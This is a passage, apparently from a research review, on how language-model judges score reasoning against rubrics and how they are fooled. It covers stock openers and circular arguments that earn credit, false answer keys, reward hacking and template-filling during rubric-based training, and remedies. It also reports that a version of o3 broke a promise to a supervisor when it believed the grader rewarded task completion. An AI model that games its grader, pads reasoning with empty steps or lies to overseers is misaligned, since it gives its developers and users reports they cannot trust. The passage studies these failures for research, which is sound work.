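| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (the repaired judge) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Claude's worst case was a blank space submitted as the answer to high-school competition problems. A larger judge was not necessarily safer. The large Qwen model averaged 66.8% and the small one 12.6%. Having the judge reason before ruling, and taking the majority of five rulings, lowered the large model's average to 50.9% but raised the small one's to 40.4%.

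Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked much better on mathematics. On grade-school problems, the large Qwen model's rate fell from 87.6% to zero. A plausible explanation is that a judge that can see the question solves it, finds that its own answer matches the reference, and loses track of what the response said. The remedy helps less outside mathematics, where many questions are hard to grade without seeing them. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

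To fix the judge, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing training set, had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each answer, typically a statement such as that the solver needs to find the mode, median and average of some donations. They labelled these sentences as failures, added them to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained a small Qwen model on the mixture. The new judge almost never credited the ten test responses, none of which appeared in the added examples. On ordinary responses, it agreed with human verdicts as closely as GPT-4o did.

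These results are for outcome scoring, where the judges only had to check whether an answer matched. But a judge that accepts "Thought process:" as a correct answer is a doubtful choice for deciding whether a step in a long solution has content. The newest judge in the table dates from 2025.

### Right answers with damaged reasoning

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, on a task closer to process scoring. They collected 1,001 solutions to school mathematics problems, each with a correct final answer but deliberately damaged reasoning. They removed an essential step from 228 solutions and shuffled the steps in 259. In another 258, they deleted a fact from the question that the solution relied on. For the remaining 256, they told Gemini 3 Flash to write circular arguments that were "logically empty,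 tautological, or purely assertive".

Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, following instructions with six graded examples, one of which was a shuffled solution marked 1. A model failed on a damaged solution if it gave full marks. Claude Fable 5 did best, marking down 83.4% of the damaged solutions, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 78.9%. GPT-5 marked down 51.6% and the older o1 only 25.2%. When the final answer was also wrong, every model marked down at least 97.4%.

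The circular arguments are the closest published test of whether current judges notice empty reasoning, and most models caught most of them. Three open models that the team analysed separately caught 88% to 100% of the circular arguments and 14% to 41% of the missing steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a small grader trained to judge individual steps, caught 91% and 49%, respectively. These results are encouraging, but the circular solutions were empty almost from start to finish and written in pompous jargon. One empty step in an otherwise sound solution would probably be harder to notice.

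The judges' errors followed two main patterns. In one, the judge solves the problem itself and checks the student's answer against its own. For example, a shuffled solution worked out how many hours of a 52-hour show someone had left to watch on Friday, but used totals before calculating them. GPT-5.4 recalculated each day's viewing, confirmed the answer of 19 hours, called the order "not ideal" and gave full marks.

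In the other pattern, the judge detects the gap but excuses it. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. In the damaged solution, 40 miles remain after the first stop, so Henry rode 25 miles between stops. DeepSeek-R1 detected that the solution omitted the 15 miles, but assumed that the student had subtracted them "internally".

DeepSeek-R1's verdict is defensible, because most readers can supply the subtraction 40 − 15 and a solution can be terse without being empty. Human graders were also close to chance on solutions with a missing step, so some of the models' low scores probably reflect disagreement about how much detail a solution needs.

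GPT-6 Astra's mistake on a circular solution is more worrying. In the problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that there must be 20 trucks because 20 plus its double makes 60. Astra gave full marks and credited the student with valid algebra, t + 2t = 60, but Astra had supplied that derivation itself. The solution isn't wholly empty, since it does check the answer.

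Sun and colleagues tested whether a right answer causes this leniency by altering the internal representations of four open models. In damaged solutions that a model had accepted, they replaced its representation of the correct answer with that of the next whole number. The verdict changed to "incorrect" in 52% to 86% of cases, so it depended on the answer. However, a wrong answer is itself a good reason to reject a solution. In one printed example, the altered model rejected the solution because of a wrong coefficient and still did not identify the circular argument.

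People did reasonably well on the same task. A group of 195 American adults marked down 74.5% of damaged solutions to grade-school problems. When they solved such problems themselves, they got 80.8% right. Their grading scores aren't directly comparable with the models' scores, because the models also graded solutions to harder problems.

### What an answer key does to a judge

Judges often have the correct answer in front of them, because benchmarks supply it. Yeadon and colleagues measured how much this helps, using the physics solutions described earlier. Including those with wrong answers, there were 237 traces from 79 questions, each written in numbered steps. Of these, 130 were sound and reached the right answer, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step. Eight models then judged whether each trace contained an error and named the first false step.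 The main measure was balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.5:

balanced accuracy = (share of flawed traces flagged + share of sound traces passed) / 2

The judges averaged 0.637 without the correct answer, 0.712 when they saw it labelled as unverified, and 0.796 when they were told it was correct. These gains may not reflect better checking of the reasoning, because a program that only compared the last line with the key would score 0.888. It would flag 83 of the 107 flawed traces and pass all 130 sound ones.

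The gain came from flawed traces with wrong answers, where the certified answer raised the share that judges flagged by 0.299. On the 24 flawed traces with right answers, the share changed by −0.083 (95% interval −0.196 to +0.030), so there is no evidence of a gain. The prompt had warned the judges that a correct answer can follow a false step.

The researchers then changed only the certified answer. They gave seven of the judges 82 traces that ended in a wrong answer and certified that answer as correct. The share flagged was 0.659 lower than with a true certificate and 0.389 lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a judge without the answer had correctly identified the false step. In 98 of these, the same judge passed the trace once the wrong answer was certified. With a true certificate, the judge did so in only 2 cases.

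The strongest judges were as vulnerable to the false certificate as the rest. Claude Fable 5 had the highest balanced accuracy without the answer, 0.844, but the share of wrong-answer traces it flagged fell from 83% to 19% with the certificate.

Yeadon and colleagues got an equally troubling result from the reverse experiment, in which they certified a wrong answer as correct for 50 sound traces. The share of traces flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 82.9% of the new flags, the judge placed the error in a middle step instead of the conclusion, even though the reasoning was sound.

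A judge that has been told an answer key is reliable has good reason to use it, but its score then reflects both the argument and whether the conclusion matches the key. The false certificates were less artificial than they sound, because the same team found many faulty reference answers in the benchmark.

A missed error matters less if the argument does not depend on it, so the researchers sorted the 24 traces with right answers by the role the false step played in it.

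| Role of the false step | Traces | Example | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with it certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, or part of an abandoned attempt | 8 | Says a matrix has rank one, later calculates its true rank | 45% | 36% |
| Side remark | 7 | Misdescribes a wave's phase when the question asks for its amplitude | 45% | 38% |
| Calculation error that does not affect the result | 7 | The same wrong factor enters twice and cancels | 57% | 55% |
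| Part of the argument for the answer | 2 | Explains a change in a violin's resonance frequency by a fall in amplitude | 88% | 56% |

Only two of the false steps undermined the argument for the answer, and judges without the answer usually caught those. Two traces are too few to estimate how often judges catch such steps, but the table suggests that much of what the judges missed would not have mattered to a user.

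This evidence covers only wrong reasoning, because the annotation rules did not count plausible but unsupported claims, or true but irrelevant ones, as errors. A template with no false sentences would therefore have passed as sound. A judge who relies on the answer may be at least as likely to pass empty text, but the experiment did not test that.

### How well do people agree?

A judge's accuracy score is only as reliable as the labels it is compared with. In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators independently marked 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 85.9% of the time on whether the trace contained an error. They agreed on the exact first false step only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if adjacent steps counted as agreement.

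The annotators also rated each trace's coherence, but 92.2% of the ratings were the same, and Yeadon and colleagues dropped the question. Ratings of emptiness might also be too uniform to be useful if graders gave only a general impression.

In the main study, physicists and a panel of models labelled the traces separately. They agreed on whether a trace had an error 79.3% of the time, and when both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time. The lead author settled 16 of the 24 labels for flawed traces with right answers. Because of this disagreement over labels, judges may be better at locating errors than their scores indicate. Without the answer, they named the right step in 26% of all flawed traces, and in 38% of the 19 traces where both groups of annotators and the final label agreed.

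People agree more when a problem has a known method of solution. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) contains 150 engineering problem templates, written as computer programs that calculate every intermediate value along with the answer. Experts labelled the steps in 300 solutions by five models, and their agreement was 0.781 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fifteen experts also reviewed the templates, with four deliberately faulty ones mixed in for each branch of engineering, and every expert rejected all four.

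When a model judge looked for bad steps in solutions with correct answers, experts confirmed only 7 of its 15 flags, a precision of 0.467. A simple program that recalculates the arithmetic shown in a solution was much more precise in a separate check, which included solutions whether or not their answers were correct. Experts confirmed 171 of its 189 flags, or 0.905. Together, the two methods found only 36% of the bad steps that experts had marked in solutions with correct answers.

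Nearly all of those bad steps were calculation errors. To test whether judges would notice a different kind of error, Gull and colleagues inserted 60 misstated rules or formulas into correct solutions without changing any numbers. The arithmetic program found none of them, and each of four model judges labelled at most about a third as errors.

Both methods would miss most empty steps. These steps contain no arithmetic to recalculate. The judge could label an irrelevant or nonsensical step "Other", but a step was flagged only if the judge labeled it a conceptual or calculation error.

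### When software checks every step

Formal proof removes the judge's discretion. The writer states a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The writer can't just say "the result follows by a standard argument" without naming an argument that the software can verify. Persuasive wording doesn't help, because the checker ignores comments.

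Even in Lean, a human reader has to check a few things. Lean has a placeholder that lets an unfinished step through with a warning, so someone has to confirm that the proof doesn't contain it and that the writer hasn't added an axiom to avoid proving something. The checker also accepts true lemmas that the proof never uses, so a formal proof can contain padding, but the padding can't replace a missing step.

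The greatest risk is that the theorem doesn't match what the writer meant. For the coat problem, Lean can confirm that 100 × 0.8 × 1.2 is less than 100, but not that the shop charges tax on the reduced price, which is a fact about the problem. A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions contradict each other. If they require a price to be both above €100 and below €80, for instance, any conclusion follows, so the proof is valid but gives no information about coats.

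Most reasoning that needs a rubric cannot be written as formal statements. No formal statement captures whether an expedition leader should turn back because a climber seems confused. Partial checks can still help. For example, a program can recalculate the arithmetic in an essay on medical doses, while the judge decides whether the dose suits the patient.

### Safeguards

Hiding the reference answer from the judge prevents an incorrect reference answer from misleading it, and makes the score a better measure of whether the judge has read the argument. But judges then miss more traces with wrong answers. A separate program can catch most of those by comparing each trace's answer with the reference answer.

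Hiding the answer key isn't enough when the judge can solve the problem itself. The judges in Sun and colleagues' experiment had no reference answer, but many worked one out and used it in the same way. Hiding the end of the trace as well might help, but the evidence so far is discouraging. When Yeadon and colleagues showed judges one step at a time with later steps hidden, balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.637 to 0.614. That test doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the conclusion, because it also made judges rule on every step separately, which gave them more chances to raise a false alarm.

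A judge can also commit to a verdict before seeing the answer and then be allowed to revise it. In the physics study, judges named the right step most often with this method, 42% of the time. But they also withdrew some correct flags after seeing that the answer was right. A team can avoid losing those flags by recording the first verdict and reviewing any trace where the two verdicts differ.

**A judge can be required to support each credit with a quotation.** It copies the words that satisfy the criterion, and a program confirms that they appear in the response. None of these studies tested the rule, but it targets a failure they recorded, in which judges cited steps missing from the response. GPT-6 Astra could not have quoted the equation t + 2t = 60, nor could DeepSeek-R1 have quoted a subtraction of 15 miles.

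Requiring the judge to quote the reasoning does little for presence criteria, because a quotation proves only that the words are there. A judge can meet the requirement by quoting "I will consider the assumptions". The requirement is much more useful for substance criteria, but it can be too strict, because a sound argument may be spread over several sentences or leave an obvious step unstated. The judge should be able to quote more than one passage and explain how they fit together.

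Asking a judge to name the faulty step makes it easier to tell whether it found the error. A verdict of "flawed" alone may be a guess, and a judge that flags nearly every trace will appear to catch nearly every error. In the physics study, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97% of the flawed traces but also 92% of the sound ones. On average, judges that weren't given the answer flagged 62% of flawed traces but correctly identified the faulty step in only 26%.

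A judge can name a step as wrong without having found a real fault, as the invented errors in the sound traces show, so someone has to check its stated reason. Asking for a false step also doesn't suit empty reasoning, which may not contain one. A better question is what each step adds beyond the problem statement and the earlier steps. If the judge answers with a claim that isn't in the step, the judge has supplied the missing content itself.

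A team can reuse the empty and terse-but-sound responses it used to set a threshold to measure how often the judge gives credit wrongly. The team mixes them with ordinary responses, without identifying them to the judge, and counts how many of each kind earn credit.

The results can correct an overall estimate. Suppose a judge credits 10% of planted empty parts and 95% of planted real ones. If the judge credits 78% of the parts in ordinary responses, the share that are real is approximately:

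(0.78 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.80

The formula estimates how many parts are real but not which ones. In this case, empty parts make up 20% of all parts but only 2.6% of those that earned credit (0.02 out of 0.78). If a model learned to write templates and 80% of the parts were empty, the same judge, with the same error rates, would give 30% of its credit to empty parts (0.08 out of 0.27). A judge good enough to test a model may therefore not be good enough to train one.

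The correction is valid only if the planted responses resemble the empty ones that models write. ETS's perfect detection of BABEL essays did not show that it could detect a student's padding. A useful set would include stock openers, real responses with the key content removed, and circular arguments in confident prose. Many should end in the correct answer, because judges are most lenient then. Some should contain a single empty step in an otherwise sound solution, which none of these experiments tested. A judge may do well on the openers but credit the emptied responses, as both judges tested by Fan and Yoon usually did. The average over the whole set would hide this problem, so the team should report the rate for each kind separately.

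## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy the rubric?

A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than in testing, because training makes the model repeat whatever earned credit. One criterion in the climbing case is "answers Maya's claim that she can monitor Alex safely". Suppose a model responds 16 times, no response meets this criterion, and the judge wrongly credits one that says "Maya's monitoring is an important factor". In a test, the mistake raises the model's average on the criterion from 0% to 6%. In training, the algorithm compares the 16 responses, so the credited one gets an advantage of +3.87 and the others get −0.26. The model then writes that sentence more often and gets more credit for it.

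The stock sentence needs only Maya's name to earn the same credit as a real answer to her, which would require an inference about the case. Training therefore tends to produce the easiest text that the judge will credit. In the run that Zhao and colleagues described, which is the most extreme case, the model ended up writing little more than openers such as "Thought process:".

### Measuring exploitation

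In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's improvement comes from such mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak judge, supplied the reward in some runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B did in others. Three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same responses against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

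Before the model was trained, the weak judge looked usable. On the model's medical answers, it agreed with the majority of the three reference judges on 82.9% of criteria and wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its verdicts. In science, the figures were 75.8% and 19.8%. The strong judge agreed with the majority on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects.

Every 25 training iterations, the team picked out the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three reference judges reject:

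exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reference judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 200 points and the reference judges all reject 130 points of that, the rate is 65%.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

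The problem also occurred in larger models. With the weak judge, the medical rate rose by about 25 points for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters too.

The rate can rise because the model runs out of real improvements, even if wrongful credits are no more frequent than before. But other scores show that quality also fell. In the weak-judge medical run, the reward calculated from the reference judges' verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's reward kept rising. The HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it ended at 31.6%.

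Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they count only unanimous rejections. The rates are lower bounds only if the three judges rarely agree to reject sound content. On a separate set of responses, the judges' unanimous rejections matched experts' "fail" labels with a macro-F1 of about 0.80, so some of the rejections were probably wrong. The team also ran each setting only once. All of this evidence concerns final responses, not reasoning traces, and the reference judges rejected both wrong and missing content.

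### Three kinds of wrongful credit

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each of the 53,447 wrongful credits, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses. The examples in the table are invented and use the climbing case.

| Kind | Share | Criterion | Response that wrongly earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Says that Alex may get worse and explains why rescue is unlikely" | "Alex may get worse." |
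| Implied content taken as stated | 34.6% | "Says that Alex's illness could be a warning for the whole team" | "Everyone should turn back to be safe." |
| Loose topical match | 29.4% | "States that confusion is an early sign of altitude sickness" | "Altitude affects health in many ways." |

Loose topical matching comes closest to template-filling. In most of these cases, 21.1% of the total, the judge checked only that the response was on the right subject, so a stock sentence can pass. In the rest, the response named a specific but different concept, which made it wrong rather than empty.

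Cases of implied content are more mixed. In 17.9% of the total, the judge inferred a claim that the response never made, from text that could be a stock phrase or a terse but sound remark. In another 16.6%, the response made the claim but left out the required reason. A response that meets half of a compound criterion usually has real content, although one that names an objection without answering it can be a template. Template-filling might therefore account for between a fifth and two-fifths of the wrongful credits, but this is a rough guess because nobody labelled the responses for emptiness.

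The weak judge gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as the strong one, but both made each type of error in nearly the same proportions. The most common error, at 32.9%, was crediting a criterion when one of its required elements was missing. The judges' instructions already said that every part had to be met, so telling a judge to be strict is not enough. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements before training would remove most opportunities for this error.

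### Better scores, worse answers

A more accurate judge cannot enforce a requirement that the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the untrained model on 500 questions. The three reference judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

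On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. Their average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The ProRubric experiments showed a similar loss of appropriateness after training on a weighted sum.

The researchers attribute this to rubrics that mostly reward the presence of content. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The first category is broader than presence criteria in the strict sense because it includes specific assertions, such as the claim that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy. The breakdown by type is more informative about template-filling.

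| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific assertion | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Clear style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| No errors or unwanted content | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

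The two largest gains were for disclaimers and topic mentions, which a stock sentence can satisfy. Scores for specific assertions also rose, so the model was not only adding boilerplate.

The judges without the rubric were not entirely neutral, because they were instructed to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. The result was also much weaker on HealthBench questions, which have rubrics written by physicians. On those questions, the untrained model won about 57% of the comparisons that had a clear winner.

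### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Running three frontier judges throughout training is expensive, so the team devised a warning signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. The model writes ten responses to each question with the rubric in its prompt. The team then calculates how probable those responses are for the same model with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

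A gap of −0.5 means that each token is, on average, 61% as probable without the rubric as with it. The gap approaches zero as the model learns to write such responses without the rubric.

The responses written with the rubric are a good target. On medical questions, even the untrained model earned 0.75 from the reference judges when it could read the rubric, about twice the 0.38 that the weak-judge run reached without it. Across the four main runs, the gap tracked the reference judges' scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 training steps of when they did. The weak judge's own score kept rising until the end of training or very near it, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

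The gap measures only how closely the model's ordinary responses resemble those it writes with the rubric in view, so it cannot be used to detect a fault in the rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Rewarding individual steps

A single score for a whole response also rewards some incorrect steps and penalizes some correct ones. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, checked about 1,000 mathematics solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model. In solutions with correct answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but would have shared the reward. In solutions with incorrect answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct but would have shared the penalty.

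Their remedy is to attach each criterion to a step. One training problem states that x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and asks for xy + 1/(xy). GPT-5 wrote the rubric after comparing correct and flawed solutions:

- **Required steps:** multiply the equations to get 12, expand the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and subtract 2 to get 10.
- **Pitfall:** leave out the 2 when expanding.
- **Bonus:** find the answer without solving for x or y.

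The model writes its solution in numbered steps, and a judge decides which criteria apply and to which step. The required steps share 0.8 points, the bonuses share 1.0 and the pitfalls share −1.0. A correct expansion therefore earns 0.27, while falling into the pitfall costs a full point. The algorithm compares each step's points with those for the same step number in the other solutions, then adds the result to the ordinary advantage for a correct answer:

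step advantage = answer advantage + (step's points − group mean for that step) / standard deviation for that step

Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 72.5%, compared with 69.0% for a model trained on one overall rubric score, the method of Gunjal and colleagues. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the averages were 75.8% and 73.1%.

The evidence that the reasoning itself improved is weaker. On AIME 2025, 14 of 30 solutions had a correct answer and no wrong steps, compared with 10 of 29 under the overall score. A difference of four solutions could be due to chance.

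After training on the overall rubric score, 48.1% of responses kept revising or repeating themselves, and 26.5% did after training on steps. Xie and colleagues interpret this looping as reward hacking, because an overall score can reward visible effort such as rechecking. The untrained model looped more often, at 56.8%, but it averaged only 0.9 self-correction phrases per response, compared with 25.4 after training on the overall score and 14.8 after training on steps. The looping is mostly redundant reasoning, and the study did not measure empty steps.

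An empty step should earn no points under such specific criteria, but it doesn't necessarily lose any. If the judge attaches no criterion to the step, its rubric adjustment is zero, and in a solution with the right answer it still receives the full answer advantage. The method also depends on comparing steps across solutions. When the team removed that comparison, the model ended up writing only a single step, and average accuracy fell to 56.8%.

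Training with the Rubric Reward Model, which grades whole solutions, also improved both answers and reasoning, so rewarding reasoning can work without grading each step.

### Filtering responses instead of rewarding steps

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, use step scores to choose which responses to train on, and base the reward only on the final answer. The model writes more responses than the training needs, for example 16 when it needs 8, and a grader scores every step. The method keeps the correct-answer responses with the highest average step scores, along with incorrect-answer responses chosen either at random or for their low scores. It keeps the sizes of the two groups as equal as possible.

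For comparison, the team also tried adding the average step score to the reward, and the model learned to write long, repetitive solutions. An average can reward this because easy steps offset a weak one. For example, four steps scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.90 have an average of 0.81, and adding six trivial steps scored 0.99 raises it to 0.92 without fixing the weak step. The result is one of the clearest examples of training that rewards padding in a reasoning trace, although the padding was not necessarily empty.

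The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with the better of two versions of the filter.

| Starting model | Reward for answers only | Step scores added to the reward | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% |

The filter had a modest effect on reasoning. Claude found flaws in 26.3% of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's correct-answer solutions. Discarding the lower-scoring half of these solutions removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, compared with about 50% expected from discarding half at random. After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of correct-answer solutions with the filter and 8% without it.

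Filtering weakens the incentive to satisfy the step grader but doesn't eliminate it, because the model still learns more from correct solutions that the grader scores highly. Experiments by Lee and Yu suggest that a grader trained to catch errors may also keep empty steps.

### Changing the judge, the sample or the rubric

Two other remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks the rubric with bad responses and repairs it before training. The table lists both alongside a stronger judge, but the effects come from different tests, so their sizes are not comparable.

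| Remedy | What changes | Reported effect | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | Who applies the criteria | Final medical exploitation rate of 65% with the weak judge, against 15–21% throughout with the strong one | Requirements missing from the rubric |
| Rubric Dropout | Which criteria count at each step | Late-training quality up 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science for an 8-billion-parameter model | Quality still falls after its peak |
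| RubricArmor | The criteria themselves | Picks the preferred response 77.1% of the time, against 74.0% for the best alternative | No direct measure of exploitation in training |

Rubric Dropout randomly drops criteria during training to make shortcuts that exploit them less reliable. All responses to a question in the same training step are graded on the same criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. On average, the dropping doesn't change the criteria's relative weights. The researchers suggest that the added noise slows exploits that depend on one criterion more than it slows broad improvement, but they offer this only as an intuition.

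GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 measured quality on separate benchmarks. When no criteria were dropped, the 8-billion-parameter model's science score peaked at 67.5% and then fell to about 46%. Its late responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of the science responses ran to the length limit. Of these training studies, this one describes template-filling most directly, though it too concerns final responses. Dropping half the criteria helped most where the rubric asked for analysis. The model met 55.9% of the criteria about comparisons, up from 41.9%, and 63.4% of those about examples, up from 59.5%.

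Even with dropout, the science score fell 16 to 18 points from its peak. The peaks were similar with and without dropout, so a team that could detect the peak would do better to stop training there. Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine was slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses was also slightly worse, perhaps because it concentrated the reward on the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

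Similar criteria can also make dropout less effective. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes all three 50% of the time, and block dropping further improved quality at every model size tested.

RubricArmor has one model write a response that is meant to pass every criterion and still be bad. If the response earns full marks and a separate judge confirms a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision must lower that response's score, and a review must confirm that it keeps the valid criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

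In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the response names Paris, so a response that places Paris in Asia earns full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location. Accuracy at picking the preferred response was 77.1% with the full method, in which the attacker writes an actual bad response, and 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects.

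The team then trained three small models on rubrics from several methods, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. It led in every comparison that controlled for length or style, which is indirect evidence of less padding. But a model in training makes far more attempts than an attacker with seven rounds, and may find weaknesses the attacker missed. The published examples involve false statements, so to protect a reasoning rubric against empty steps, a team would need to tell the attacker to write templates.

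### Learning to side with the grader

These remedies are meant to make the reward harder to exploit, but training may also teach a model to pay attention to the grader itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking when its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model can hack its reward by skipping difficult software tests out of habit, without representing a grader at all, while a reward-seeking model can behave well whenever it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

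The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved during reinforcement learning and had no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task.

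| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the main effect came from believing that the grader rewards honesty, which almost stopped the lying. The team found a similar trend for neutral choices of coding style. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users or developers, while its preferences between the other parties changed much less.

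These results come from one training run, and Højmark and colleagues did not test reasoning rubrics or empty steps. If a model trained on such a rubric became reward-seeking, it might write substantial steps when it expected a grader to read them and template steps otherwise. Its rubric score would look the same as that of a model that always wrote substantial steps. Researchers could test for this with the same method by teaching one copy of the model that graders read the steps and another that they check only the answer, then comparing how often each writes empty steps.

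## Does a written step do any work in producing the answer?

A judge with a rubric sees only the text, so it can assess whether a step gives the reader a sound reason for the answer, but not whether the model depended on that step. Researchers have to change the trace or look inside the model to find that out.

A step can be sound without being used to produce the answer. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty describe a medical question about a man with bladder cancer who develops ringing in his ears after chemotherapy. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one step tracing the symptom to the drug cisplatin and another explaining how cisplatin acts on DNA. Both steps are sound, but Claude gave the same correct answer when the researchers deleted either one.

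A model can also depend on unsound reasoning. When Nvidia's Nemotron-Ultra solved grade-school mathematics problems, deleting a step changed its answer in 89% of cases, but only 43% of its original answers were right.

### How the tests work

The table applies the main tests to the coat problem. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

| Test | On the coat problem | What can mislead |
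|---|---|---|
| Delete a step | Remove "Tax on €80 is €16" and ask for the answer again | The model recalculates the tax |
| Show one step alone | Give the question and only "The discount leaves €80" | The model solves the problem from the question |
| Shuffle the steps | Put the total before the discount | The model restores the order |
| Corrupt a step | Change €16 to €18 | The model notices the error and ignores it |
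| Force an early answer | Stop after the discount and ask for the answer | The model guesses correctly |
| Read the activations | Train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answer partway through the trace | Later steps might still have changed the answer |

Basu and Chakraborty applied the deletion and single-step tests to 16 models, and the shuffling test to most of them. They split each response into sentences, then asked the same model to answer from the question and the sentences they had kept. Step necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share that recover the answer when shown alone with the question. The researchers combine the two:

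score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Suppose a model writes six steps about whether a film review is positive. Deleting either of two steps changes its answer, and one step is enough on its own to recover the answer. Necessity is 2/6, or 0.33, and sufficiency is 1/6, or 0.17, so the score is 2/6 × (1 − 1/6), or 0.28.

A step can have high sufficiency without being informative. A capable model can classify most film reviews without help, so even "There are several factors to weigh" would probably count as sufficient.

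### Genuine, scaffolding and decorative reasoning

Basu and Chakraborty also asked models to answer without writing any steps. They call the reasoning genuine if writing steps raises accuracy by more than 20 percentage points and necessity is above 20%. If accuracy rises that much but necessity is 20% or lower, they call it scaffolding, meaning that writing helps but no particular sentence matters much. If neither condition holds, they call it decorative.

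| Model | Task | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Film reviews | 88.3% | 1.6% | 0.87 | Genuine |
| Nemotron-Ultra | Mathematics | 88.7% | 11.1% | 0.79 | Genuine |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Film reviews | 37.1% | 60.7% | 0.15 | Genuine |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Mathematics | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.00 | Scaffolding |
| GPT-5.4 | Film reviews | 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.00 | Decorative |

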